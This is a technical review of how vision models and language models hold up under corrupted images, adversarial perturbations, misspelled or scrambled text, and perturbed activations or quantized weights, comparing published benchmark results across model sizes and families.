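With the largest pretraining set, ViTs gained more from added parameters than ResNets did. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 multiplied the parameters by 3.6 and reduced the error on corrupted images by about a quarter, from 32.3% to 23.9%. The ResNets needed 4.7 times the parameters for a similar reduction, from 35.8% to 26.6%. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ViTs had this advantage on ImageNet-C but not on most of the other robustness tests.

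Model size and data interact in the same way when image backgrounds are misleading. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well in training by relying on the background. They scored each model on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst.

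After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViTs with 6, 22 and 86 million parameters scored 71.7%, 85.5% and 89.3%, and the best ResNet scored 80.5%. Transformers of the same three sizes pretrained on the smaller ImageNet dataset scored 41.8%, 46.7% and 44.6%, while the corresponding ResNets scored 60% to 65%. Those Transformers were also trained with different image augmentations, so the pretraining set was not the only difference.

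### What clean accuracy leaves unexplained

Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures suggest that, among models with the same architecture and pretraining set, those that are more accurate on clean images are generally also more accurate on corrupted ones. For the ResNets, the rankings by clean accuracy and by ImageNet-C performance are identical for all three pretraining sets. For the ViTs, the two rankings differ only slightly, and only with ImageNet-21k pretraining.

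The match does not hold when architecture, size or pretraining data changes. All five models in the next table classify about 84% or 85% of clean photographs correctly, but they differ by up to 11 points on corrupted ones.

| Model | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x3 | 12.8 million | 84.1 | 59.9 | 29% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 12.8 million | 84.8 | 65.3 | 23% |
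| ViT-B/16 | 12.8 million | 84.0 | 65.8 | 22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 300 million | 84.1 | 67.7 | 20% |
| ViT-L/32 | 300 million | 84.4 | 70.9 | 16% |

Robustness is therefore partly separate from clean accuracy, and here it grows with model size and data even when clean accuracy barely changes. Clean accuracy gives a useful first estimate of robustness, but it would not have predicted most of the difference between the first and last rows.

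Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, reached a similar result using mean corruption error, where lower is better. ViT-L/16 scored 45.5 and ResNet-101x3 scored 58.3, though both were trained on ImageNet-21k and had similar accuracy on clean images (85.2% and 84.7%). This is only partly an independent replication, because Paul and Chen used the same two published families of models as Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

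ViTs did better on nearly all the corruptions Paul and Chen tested at the highest severity. The exception was a change in contrast, which they could not explain. The overall advantage can't be attributed to attention from this comparison, because the two families were trained with different optimizers and only the ViTs used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The training method can also matter more than the architecture. A convolutional network trained with Noisy Student, which combines extra data with strong image augmentation, scored 28.3, further ahead of the ViT than the ViT was of the ResNet.

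### Smaller patches

ViTs with 16-pixel patches classified corrupted images more accurately than those with 32-pixel patches. With the largest pretraining set, the smaller patches raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 62.8% to 67.7% for ViT-Base and from 70.9% to 76.1% for ViT-Large. Clean accuracy rose too, but the relative drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrank, from 16% to 13% for ViT-Large.

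Smaller patches can make a model more robust with almost no change in the number of parameters, but they require more computation. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches, and Paul and Chen list about four times as much computation for ViT-B/16 as for ViT-B/32.

Larger patches did have the advantage of greater reliance on shape. In a test with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, ViT-L/32 went by shape in 62% of cases and ViT-L/16 in 54%. Earlier research on convolutional networks had linked greater reliance on shape to better performance on distorted images, but ViT-L/16 was more robust to corruption than ViT-L/32 despite relying more on texture.

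### Changes designed to cause an error

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over a set of corruptions $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

An adversarial test asks how often the model is right under every allowed change:

$$P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big).$$

An attacker cannot try every $\delta$, so they use the model's gradients to search for a harmful one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to one gray level out of 255, which a person cannot see. They used two attacks on 1,000 images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes eight smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time.

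ViT-L/16, pretrained on 300 million images, gets 76% right on ImageNet-C, where the damage is often easy to see. But PGD, an adversarial attack that alters an image over several steps, cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 19.7%. ResNet-101x3 fell by almost the same amount, from 86.1% to 19.5%. Under a weaker one-step attack, the ResNet did better, with 48.8% accuracy compared with the ViT's 43.2%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the ViT's single large patch-embedding step makes it easier to find a harmful pattern in one attack step.

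Larger models were more accurate under PGD, up to a point. With the largest pretraining set, ViT-B/16 scored 5.4% and ViT-L/16 scored 19.7%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report diminishing returns above about 300 million parameters, but the evidence is thin. They left ViT-Huge out of this test, which leaves only two ResNets to support the claim. The ResNet with 401 million parameters scored 19.5%, and the one with 965 million scored 17.9%.

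They also report that pretraining on more data improves resistance to these attacks. Their table shows this for the ResNets and ViT-L/16, but not for ViT-B/16. As ViT-B/16's pretraining set grew, its accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% to 10.3% and then 5.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 52.2% to 67.7%. Average-case robustness (ImageNet-C) and worst-case robustness (PGD) therefore need to be measured separately.

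The attacks barely transferred between the two architectures. Perturbations that cut ViT-B/16's accuracy from 85.6% to 5.4% lowered ResNet-101x1's by only 2.5 points, and perturbations computed for the ResNet lowered the ViT's by 0.4 points. Such small perturbations do damage because they are fitted to a particular model, and to other models they are close to harmless noise.

A third attack applied 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees to each image. A model failed on an image if any combination produced a wrong label. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. A 16-pixel shift moves an object by half the width of a 32-pixel patch, changing the contents of nearly every patch.

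### Newer image encoders

Since 2021, general-purpose image encoders have largely replaced classifiers trained for one task. An encoder turns an image into a vector, and a user can train a small classifier on that vector without changing the encoder. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a family of such encoders that Meta trained without labels. Their ImageNet-C error scores were 54.4 for the small version, 42.7 for the base and 31.5 for the large. Error falls as clearly with size in this family as it did for ViTs with plenty of pretraining data.

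The data trend is harder to interpret because small models now often learn by imitating large ones, a method called distillation. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) distilled DINOv2 models into new ones using only 1.2 million images. The new models beat DINOv2 versions of the same size on ImageNet-C, with error scores of 50.5, 38.6 and 29.9. Size still made a large difference among the distilled models. The small image set was enough because the teachers had learned from 142 million images, so counting only the images a model itself has seen can badly understate the data it depends on.

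*DINOv3* (2025) compares Meta's next encoder with its main competitors, training a linear classifier on top of each.

| Encoder | Parameters (approx.) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 1.9 billion | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 (largest) | 1.1 billion | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AIMv2 | 3 billion | 87.9 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | 89.1 | 30.0 |
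| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | 87.9 | 33.0 |

The largest encoder in the table has the worst score, and Web-DINO does much worse than DINOv3 at the same size. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on corrupted images. SigLIP 2 is nearly two points ahead of DINOv2 on clean photographs but well behind it on corrupted ones. DINOv3 improves on DINOv2, but Meta changed the model's size, training data and training method together, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one of them.

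Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found a case where the size trend seems to reverse. They applied nine perturbations at five strengths each and measured how far an image's vector moved, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting vectors. The vectors moved less in the larger of two DINOv2 models. In CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, they moved more in the larger of two ViTs under every perturbation. They also moved more in the larger of two CLIP ResNets, except in a few cases on a set of food photographs.

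However, a vector can move without changing the predicted label. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy only for the larger ViT of each family, so they did not show that larger CLIP models lose more accuracy than smaller ones. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-type models on corruptions chosen for particular fields and found that larger Transformers were the most robust overall, while smaller patches helped in only some fields. The reversal in CLIP has so far been shown only in vectors, and the two ViTs also differ slightly in patch size.

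Where Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, the drop depended heavily on the kind of corruption. Blurring images as if seen through textured glass lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 by an average of 9.4 points, from 68.4% on clean images, while sensor-like noise lowered it by 2.4. The largest DINOv2 model's accuracy fell from 86.6% by 3.7 points with the blur and 0.9 with the noise.

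### When the corruptions are no longer new

Models may score well on ImageNet-C partly because they saw similar corruptions in training. Photographs collected from the web include many that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found images resembling all four of ImageNet-C's groups of corruptions in LAION, a web collection used to train many encoders.

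Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They reduced the task to 16 broad classes so that people could take part. To check that the images were still recognizable, they fine-tuned a ViT-Huge on pictures with the same distortions, which raised its accuracy from 57% to 88%. The gain also shows how much training on a corruption can help a model.

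This bears on the data trend of 2021. The 300 million images in JFT probably included many more naturally blurred and noisy photographs than ImageNet did, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues could not tell from their experiment whether the robustness came from this exposure or from a more general ability to cope with damage. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a classifier that works in fog, but it matters a lot for predicting how the classifier will handle damage nobody anticipated.

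Results on the new distortions suggest that familiarity does not explain all of the gains. The best model, a large ViT from the EVA family, scored 67.5%, while the best of 19 human participants scored 55.2% and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. However, people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, and the models may have used traces of background that people ignored. Size helped in some cases. The large version of the BEiT-v2 encoder scored 47.7%, compared with 42.2% for the base version.

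Clean accuracy again explained only part of the difference in robustness. Two ViT-Base models scored 85.4% and 85.5% on clean ImageNet but 36.4% and 47.1% on the distorted images. The more robust model used 16-pixel patches and the other used 32-pixel patches, but their pretraining data also differed.

Modern convolutional networks also did well. ConvNeXt-XXL, pretrained on LAION, scored 54.8%, close to the 57.3% of a ViT-Huge that was also pretrained on LAION and had the same clean accuracy. The ViTs' large lead over ResNets in 2021 therefore did not extend to convolutional networks in general.

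### Models that read images and text

In a multimodal model, an image encoder passes its vectors to a language model, which can sometimes guess the answer to a question without the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, allow for this by dividing the loss from a corruption by the benefit of having the image at all:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}}.$$

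A relative corruption error of 100% means that the corrupted image is no more useful than no image. The tests covered open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters under 133 corruption settings. The next table gives the average relative corruption error on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4, 8 and 30 billion) | 3.9% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
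| InternVL3.5 (4, 8 and 14 billion) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Molmo2 (4 and 8 billion) | 5.5% | – | 4.4% |

Larger models did a little better in two of the families, but the family mattered more than the size. The smallest Qwen model lost less than the largest InternVL model. Most of the parameters belong to the language part, so total parameter count is a weak test of whether a larger image encoder helps. The scores are also based on 869 questions, too few for a one-point difference to mean much.

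On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions that depend more on knowledge and reasoning, the Qwen models seemed to become less robust as they grew, with errors of −6.8%, 4.7% and 12.1%. However, a model can appear robust to image corruption because it makes little use of the images. The smallest model answered 31.5% of questions correctly with clean images, only 7 points more than with no image, and did slightly better on average when the images were corrupted. The largest gained 17 points from clean images, so corruption could lower its score more.

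Across the nine models in the main comparison, mild glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Resampling the image caused the worst losses, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these differences arise because the models divide images into patches, since glass blur and resampling disturb the fine structure inside each patch and darkening does not. They did not test this explanation, but it fits CLIP's heavy losses under glass blur.

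## Benchmark comparisons on misspelled and scrambled text

Unlike blur in an image, a typing error can change how many vectors a model receives as well as their values.

### How one letter changes several tokens

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). The tokenizer encodes "young" as one token but splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The model then looks up an embedding for each of these two tokens. Neither embedding has a built-in connection to the one for "young", and "you" is itself a common word with a different meaning.

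In these tests, both the letters and their grouping into tokens changed. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested the effect of grouping alone on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They kept the spelling intact but fed every character to the model as its own token. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Splitting each word once at a random point lowered each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both models can evidently read correctly spelled words that are split into unfamiliar tokens.

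Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that misspellings hurt models mainly by splitting words into unusual tokens. They altered one letter in 10% of the words and compared this with adding fillers such as "um". Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with keyboard neighbours, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. It scored 84.0% with fillers, so longer prompts do not explain the larger drops.

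Letters and tokens still change together, and the closer control doesn't separate their effects either. On 500 problems with prompts of nearly equal length, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors, 66.2% with neutral padding and 68.2% with swapped letters. The swaps fragmented the text as much as the keyboard errors did, yet did less harm than padding. Differences of two points could also be due to chance in a sample this small. The test with intact spelling is more direct and suggests that wrong or missing letters cause most of the harm.

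How a tokenizer groups characters matters when it merges wrong letters with correct ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two "A"s. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with its neighbours, and the anomaly disappeared when they made each character a separate token.

How much noise harms GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, depends partly on whether the noise is measured in characters or tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's average loss per token on Wikipedia text. Changing 5% of the characters raised the loss from 3.9 to 6.1, replacing 5% of the tokens raised it to 4.8, and shuffling a stretch containing 5% of the tokens raised it to 4.4. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because changing 5% of the characters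 damages about 23% of five-letter words. When the share changed was 30% instead of 5%, replacing tokens raised the loss most.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator of realistic typing errors from the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It alters long words more often and leaves numbers alone, because changing a number could change the correct answer.

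The study tested 18 open models on sentence inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation. The table gives the relative drop in score at a 10% error rate for the instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests. The loss in points, calculated from the reported scores, is in brackets.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
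| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

In Gemma and OLMo, the largest model loses about as many points to typing errors as the smallest, but its relative drop is smaller because it starts from a much higher score. This improvement is still real, because the smallest Gemma has few points to lose. It scores only about 24 on clean text, and some of that comes from guessing on multiple-choice questions, which typing errors don't affect. In Qwen, neither the points lost nor the relative drop improves with size.

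Instruction tuning raised scores but didn't make the models more robust. On mathematics, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words contained errors. Zhao and colleagues report that tuned models often lost as many points as their base versions, or more. Tuned models start from higher scores, so they would compare somewhat better if the drops were measured relative to those scores. Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised scores without narrowing the gap between scores on clean and misspelled text.

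At a 40% error rate, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma solved 42.7% of mathematics problems when the typing errors were based on the keyboard layout, but only 26.0% when the same four kinds of edit ignored it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the model's pretraining data contained realistic errors. If so, the result parallels the one for image encoders, which had been trained on many blurred and noisy photographs from the web.

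### Misspellings from Wikipedia

For *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected real misspellings by comparing successive versions of Wikipedia pages. They fine-tuned nine models on clean text, then replaced roughly one word in ten in the test sentences with misspellings. The tasks were sentence inference, sorting voice commands by intent, and recognizing names. Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelled names, so they simulated keyboard errors for that task.

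The 13-billion-parameter version of Google's mT5 lost the least to noise, an average of 2.3 points across tasks and languages. The smallest mT5, with 300 million parameters, was next at 2.5 points, although Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues describe it in their text as the most vulnerable of the family. Its loss is small partly because its clean scores are low. On sentence inference, where guessing would give 33%, the drops as a share of the clean score above chance are 12.5%, 12.7%, 10.9%, 9.8% and 8.1% from the smallest mT5 to the largest. Size helps on that task, but a 43-fold increase in parameters removes only about a third of the drop.

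Falcon and BLOOM, each with 7 billion parameters, did worse overall than much smaller models. The table shows how many points each model lost, and its last column gives the relative drop for names.

| Model | Inference | Intent | Names | Names, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (179 million) | 6.5 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-R (279 million) | 6.1 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 5.7 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
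| BLOOM (7 billion) | 5.4 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 14.3% |
| mT5 (13 billion) | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.3% |

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues think mT5 leads mainly because of its training data, since by their count it saw far more text than the other models. But by the same count, Falcon and BLOOM saw more text than mBERT and XLM-R, and they had a clear advantage only on natural language inference. The counts also look unreliable, because XLM-R has the lowest even though its training set is listed in the paper as 2.5 terabytes. mT5's lead on named entity recognition disappears when measured relative to each model's score on clean text, because its clean scores were about half of mBERT's.

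Their other explanation is the training objective. Falcon and BLOOM learned to predict the next token, while mBERT and XLM-R learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. This fits the results for names but not for inference, where Falcon and BLOOM lost less than mBERT and XLM-R. Falcon and BLOOM also use byte-level BPE tokenizers, which none of the other models do, so the tokenizer could be responsible. The overall ranking rests on a single task with simulated errors, which is thin support for a general weakness of next-token models.

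### Typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

In their 30-Typo setting, Zhuo and colleagues select 30% of the words that contain only English letters and are at least three letters long. They then make four edits to each selected word, in this order: delete an inner letter, replace a letter with a similar-looking or nearby character, swap two neighbouring characters, and insert a random letter. For example, "World" can become "w0adl". This is far harsher than one slip per word, which explains why the losses are so much larger than in the multilingual study.

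30-Shuffle instead scrambles all the letters within 30% of the eligible words, and 100-Shuffle does this to all of them. 1-Inj inserts an invisible Unicode character after every visible one, so the text looks normal to a person but reaches the model in fragments. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that Qwen3 models solved without a separate thinking phase.

| Parameters | Clean | 30-Typo | 30-Shuffle | 100-Shuffle | 1-Inj | Relative drop, 30-Typo |
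|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 59.0 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4 | 30.1 | 44.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 billion | 90.9 | 33.1 | 57.5 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 64% |
| 8 billion | 93.2 | 45.9 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 51% |
| 14 billion | 94.7 | 54.0 | 75.8 | 26.7 | 11.7 | 43% |
| 32 billion | 95.8 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 35% |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 94.1 | 48.2 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 49% |
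| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 94.8 | 50.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 47% |

Every model performed better on 30-Shuffle than on 30-Typo, although shuffled words are harder for people to read. One explanation is that shuffling keeps all the letters, whereas deletion and replacement remove some. When Zhuo and colleagues applied the four edits separately, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, which supports this explanation. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) had already shown that GPT-4 could restore heavily scrambled text almost perfectly.

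The two models that use only some of their parameters for each token don't consistently follow the size trend. On 30-Typo, the 30-billion-parameter model falls between the ordinary 8- and 14-billion models. The 235-billion-parameter model does worse than the 32-billion one on that test, but better on shuffled letters and invisible characters.

Robustness to one kind of noise didn't guarantee robustness to another. Llama-3.1-70B matched Qwen3-32B at 62.5% on 30-Typo but solved only 10.0% of the problems with invisible characters.

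### How much of the benefit of size survives

The 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models give good evidence that size helps against noise itself. Their clean scores differ by only 2.6 points, but their 30-Typo scores differ by 16. The relative drop is 51% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger, and almost none of that difference comes from the larger model's better clean score. However, GSM8K is too easy to separate these models on clean text. The larger model may be better at mathematics in a way the clean scores don't show, and that could help it work out what a damaged problem means.

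Models differ in accuracy on clean text, so Tsuji and colleagues tested each model only on definitions it had answered correctly in their original form. They then inserted one character into the most important token of each definition. Larger Gemma 2 models were again more robust. The 2-billion-parameter model got 14% of the altered definitions wrong, the 9-billion model 7% and the 27-billion model 5%, though the set of definitions differed between models.

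Other measurements show little or no benefit from scale. In the multilingual study, the smallest and largest Qwen3 models had the same relative drop. Chan and colleagues compared the text GPT-2 models generated from clean prompts with the text they generated after 5% of the prompt's tokens were changed. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference was 0.18 for all four model sizes. However, generated text can diverge after one different word, so this measure may be too crude to detect an effect of size.

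Much of the benefit of size therefore remains when robustness is measured by relative drop, but only within some families. The largest model's drop is about a third to two thirds smaller than the smallest model's in Gemma, OLMo, mT5 on sentence inference (after subtracting guessing) and the ordinary Qwen3 models on GSM8K. Across families, parameter count predicts robustness poorly, as it does for image models. None of these comparisons varied depth and width separately, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from extra layers.

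### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning can restore the text before solving the problem. Qwen3-30B did this for almost every problem in the 30-Typo and shuffling settings, even without a separate thinking phase. To test whether this helped, Zhuo and colleagues told the model either to rewrite the problem first or not to. On 30-Shuffle, it solved 76.0% of problems when told to rewrite and 68.8% when told not to, compared with 48.7% and 47.6% on 30-Typo. Rewriting seems to help mainly when the noisy text still contains the original letters.

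A longer thinking phase had mixed effects. The table gives accuracy without and with thinking. For DeepSeek, it compares the company's chat and reasoner models.

| Model | 30-Typo | 100-Shuffle | 1-Inj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.2 → 61.6 | 40.7 → 38.4 | 43.4 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 → 68.4 | 71.6 → 58.0 | 66.3 → 79.8 |
| DeepSeek | 69.0 → 74.8 | 82.6 → 90.4 | 82.2 → 88.5 |

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, which lost more accuracy to typing errors when it used reasoning. Averaged over four benchmarks, keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off (a relative drop of 10%), and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high (a relative drop of 16%). Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so written reasoning may help less on them than on GSM8K. The two studies also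 differ in the models they tested and the severity of the errors.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as the largest loss from keyboard errors of any model they tested. It is the largest in absolute terms, but Llama-3.1-8B (21%) and Mistral-7B (19%) had larger relative drops. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on harder mathematics, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a US competition. Accuracy generally fell as the error rate rose, and the larger models held up better.

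### Neurons and heads that respond to misspellings

Tsuji and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that deal with typing errors. A neuron here is one number in the expanded vector between an MLP sublayer's two matrices. For each neuron $n$, they averaged its activation $s_n$ over three versions of the same definitions: clean, misspelled, and correctly spelled but split into as many tokens as the misspelled version ("y" and "oung" for "young"). A neuron's score was

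$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\ s_n^{\text{split}}\big).$$

A high score marks a neuron that responds more to the misspelling than to an unusual split. The top 0.5% are called "typo neurons". All the models had many in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in the last fifth. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a misspelling, more of the typo neurons lay 20% to 40% of the way through the network than when it failed.

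"Typo neurons" seem to be less specialized than their name suggests. Setting them to zero in the smallest Gemma 2 lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, whereas zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But it also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so the model uses these neurons for clean text too. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disrupts.

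The study measured how much more narrowly or widely each attention head spread its attention over misspelled text. The heads that changed most spread it more widely, which would make sense if the model were using context to work out the word. In the smallest Gemma 2, removing the 1.5% of heads that changed most lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 75%, while removing random heads lowered it to 80%. In the largest model, removing random heads had the greater effect, lowering accuracy from 95% to 33%, compared with 67% for the selected heads. Each experiment was run only once, so that result may be due to a random selection that happened to include important heads.

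Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention goes to damaged tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B this share peaked in the middle layers and again near the end, and in Qwen3.5-9B it was highest in later layers. Suppressing attention to outlying tokens lowered accuracy, which counts against the explanation that the fragments distract the model. They also tested the effect of restoring clean information to Llama's run on damaged text, using 100 GSM8K problems. Restoring the clean tokens' embeddings recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both the embeddings and the attention pattern recovered 71%. Restoring only the attention pattern increased the loss by 41%. These estimates have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a clean attention pattern helps little while the tokens it points to are still wrong.

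Later layers don't necessarily correct the changes that noisy input makes to the residual stream. emilyzfliu's *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* compared GPT-2 small's activations on clean and damaged text at each layer. After random token replacement, the activations stayed close in the early layers and diverged most sharply around layers 6 and 7 of 12. Shuffling the tokens made them diverge more slowly, again mostly in the middle and later layers.

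## Experiments that disturb activations and weights

Experimenters can also shift the residual stream slightly at one layer, add noise to the weights, or round the weights to fewer digits, all of which are milder than corrupting the input or deleting a layer. They can make these disturbances as small as they like and check whether later layers shrink or magnify the resulting error.

An error's size means little without the size of the stream. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$, which is severe in a stream of length 10 and negligible in one of length 1,000. A better measure is the relative error. With a bar for the disturbed model, as before, it is

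$$R_l = \frac{\|\bar h_l - h_l\|}{\|h_l\|}.$$

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the stream gradually from one real state to another instead of adding random noise. They ran two prompts, A and B, and recorded the stream at the last token after the first layer. Then they ran prompt A again, but replaced that vector with

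$$h_A + \alpha\,(h_B - h_A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final stream moved.

When the two prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely moved at first as $\alpha$ increased, then jumped, then barely moved again. Other pairs like this gave the same pattern. If the later layers simply passed the shift along, the final stream would move in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Later layers damp a shift that stays inside a region and amplify one that crosses its edge. The output changed almost linearly when the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", probably because both lie in the same region.

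In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models (OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 to 7 billion) and grew steeper with training. Models with random weights had no jump. Depth can't fully explain the effect of size, because the two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. A model with a steeper jump is less affected by small shifts but reacts more abruptly to a shift that is large enough.

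Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, used a similar method to study corrupted prompts. They moved the stream in four steps from its state on a clean prompt to its state on a corrupted one, and compared the change in the answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with a straight-line prediction. After the first step, a quarter of the way, the prediction was close whether or not the model eventually answered correctly, though the error was about twice as large when the model failed as when it recovered. At the full distance, the error was four to eight times as large when the model failed.

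Garg and Beck attribute the widening gap to curvature, but under their quadratic approximation both errors would grow sixteenfold between the first step and the last, so their ratio would not change. The widening suggests something more abrupt, such as the edge of a stable region, though they did not test for one.

### Rounding as noise in every layer

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, usually to save memory, which adds a small error to every layer at once. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, from 16 bits to a 4-bit format without retraining. The rounded weight matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 with the originals, which corresponds to a relative error of about 9%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

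Rounded weights are close to the originals, but this usual explanation for why trained models tolerate rounding is incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested it by rounding a randomly initialized copy of the same model. The copy's weights stayed just as close to their originals, yet the relative error in its final stream was 6.7 times that of the trained model. Training must therefore have produced something that limits the error.

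The explanation starts from simple geometry. Let $e_l$ be the error in the stream after layer $l$, and $\Delta_l$ the error in what that layer adds. Then

$$\|e_l\|^2 = \|e_{l-1}\|^2 + \|\Delta_l\|^2 + 2\, e_{l-1}\cdot\Delta_l.$$

Suppose the inherited error has length 10 and the new one has length 3. If they are at right angles, the total error has length 10.4. If the cosine between them is −0.15, the squared length is 100 + 9 − 9 = 100, so the total stays at 10. A slight tendency for new errors to point against old ones is enough to stop the growth.

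Chen and colleagues found this tendency in more than four fifths of the trained model's layers. In the equation for squared relative error, this tendency cancelled 63% of the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused, and growth of the stream cancelled another 18%. In the random model, the two together cancelled less than 0.1%.

In layers 17 to 48, they then kept the size of each new error but turned it at right angles to the inherited error. The final relative error almost tripled. When they reversed the new errors that had opposed the inherited ones, it rose more than eightfold. Nearly all the cancellation came from the layers' response to errors in their input, and almost none from the rounding of their own weights. Trained layers therefore partly correct errors from earlier layers, at least errors of this kind.

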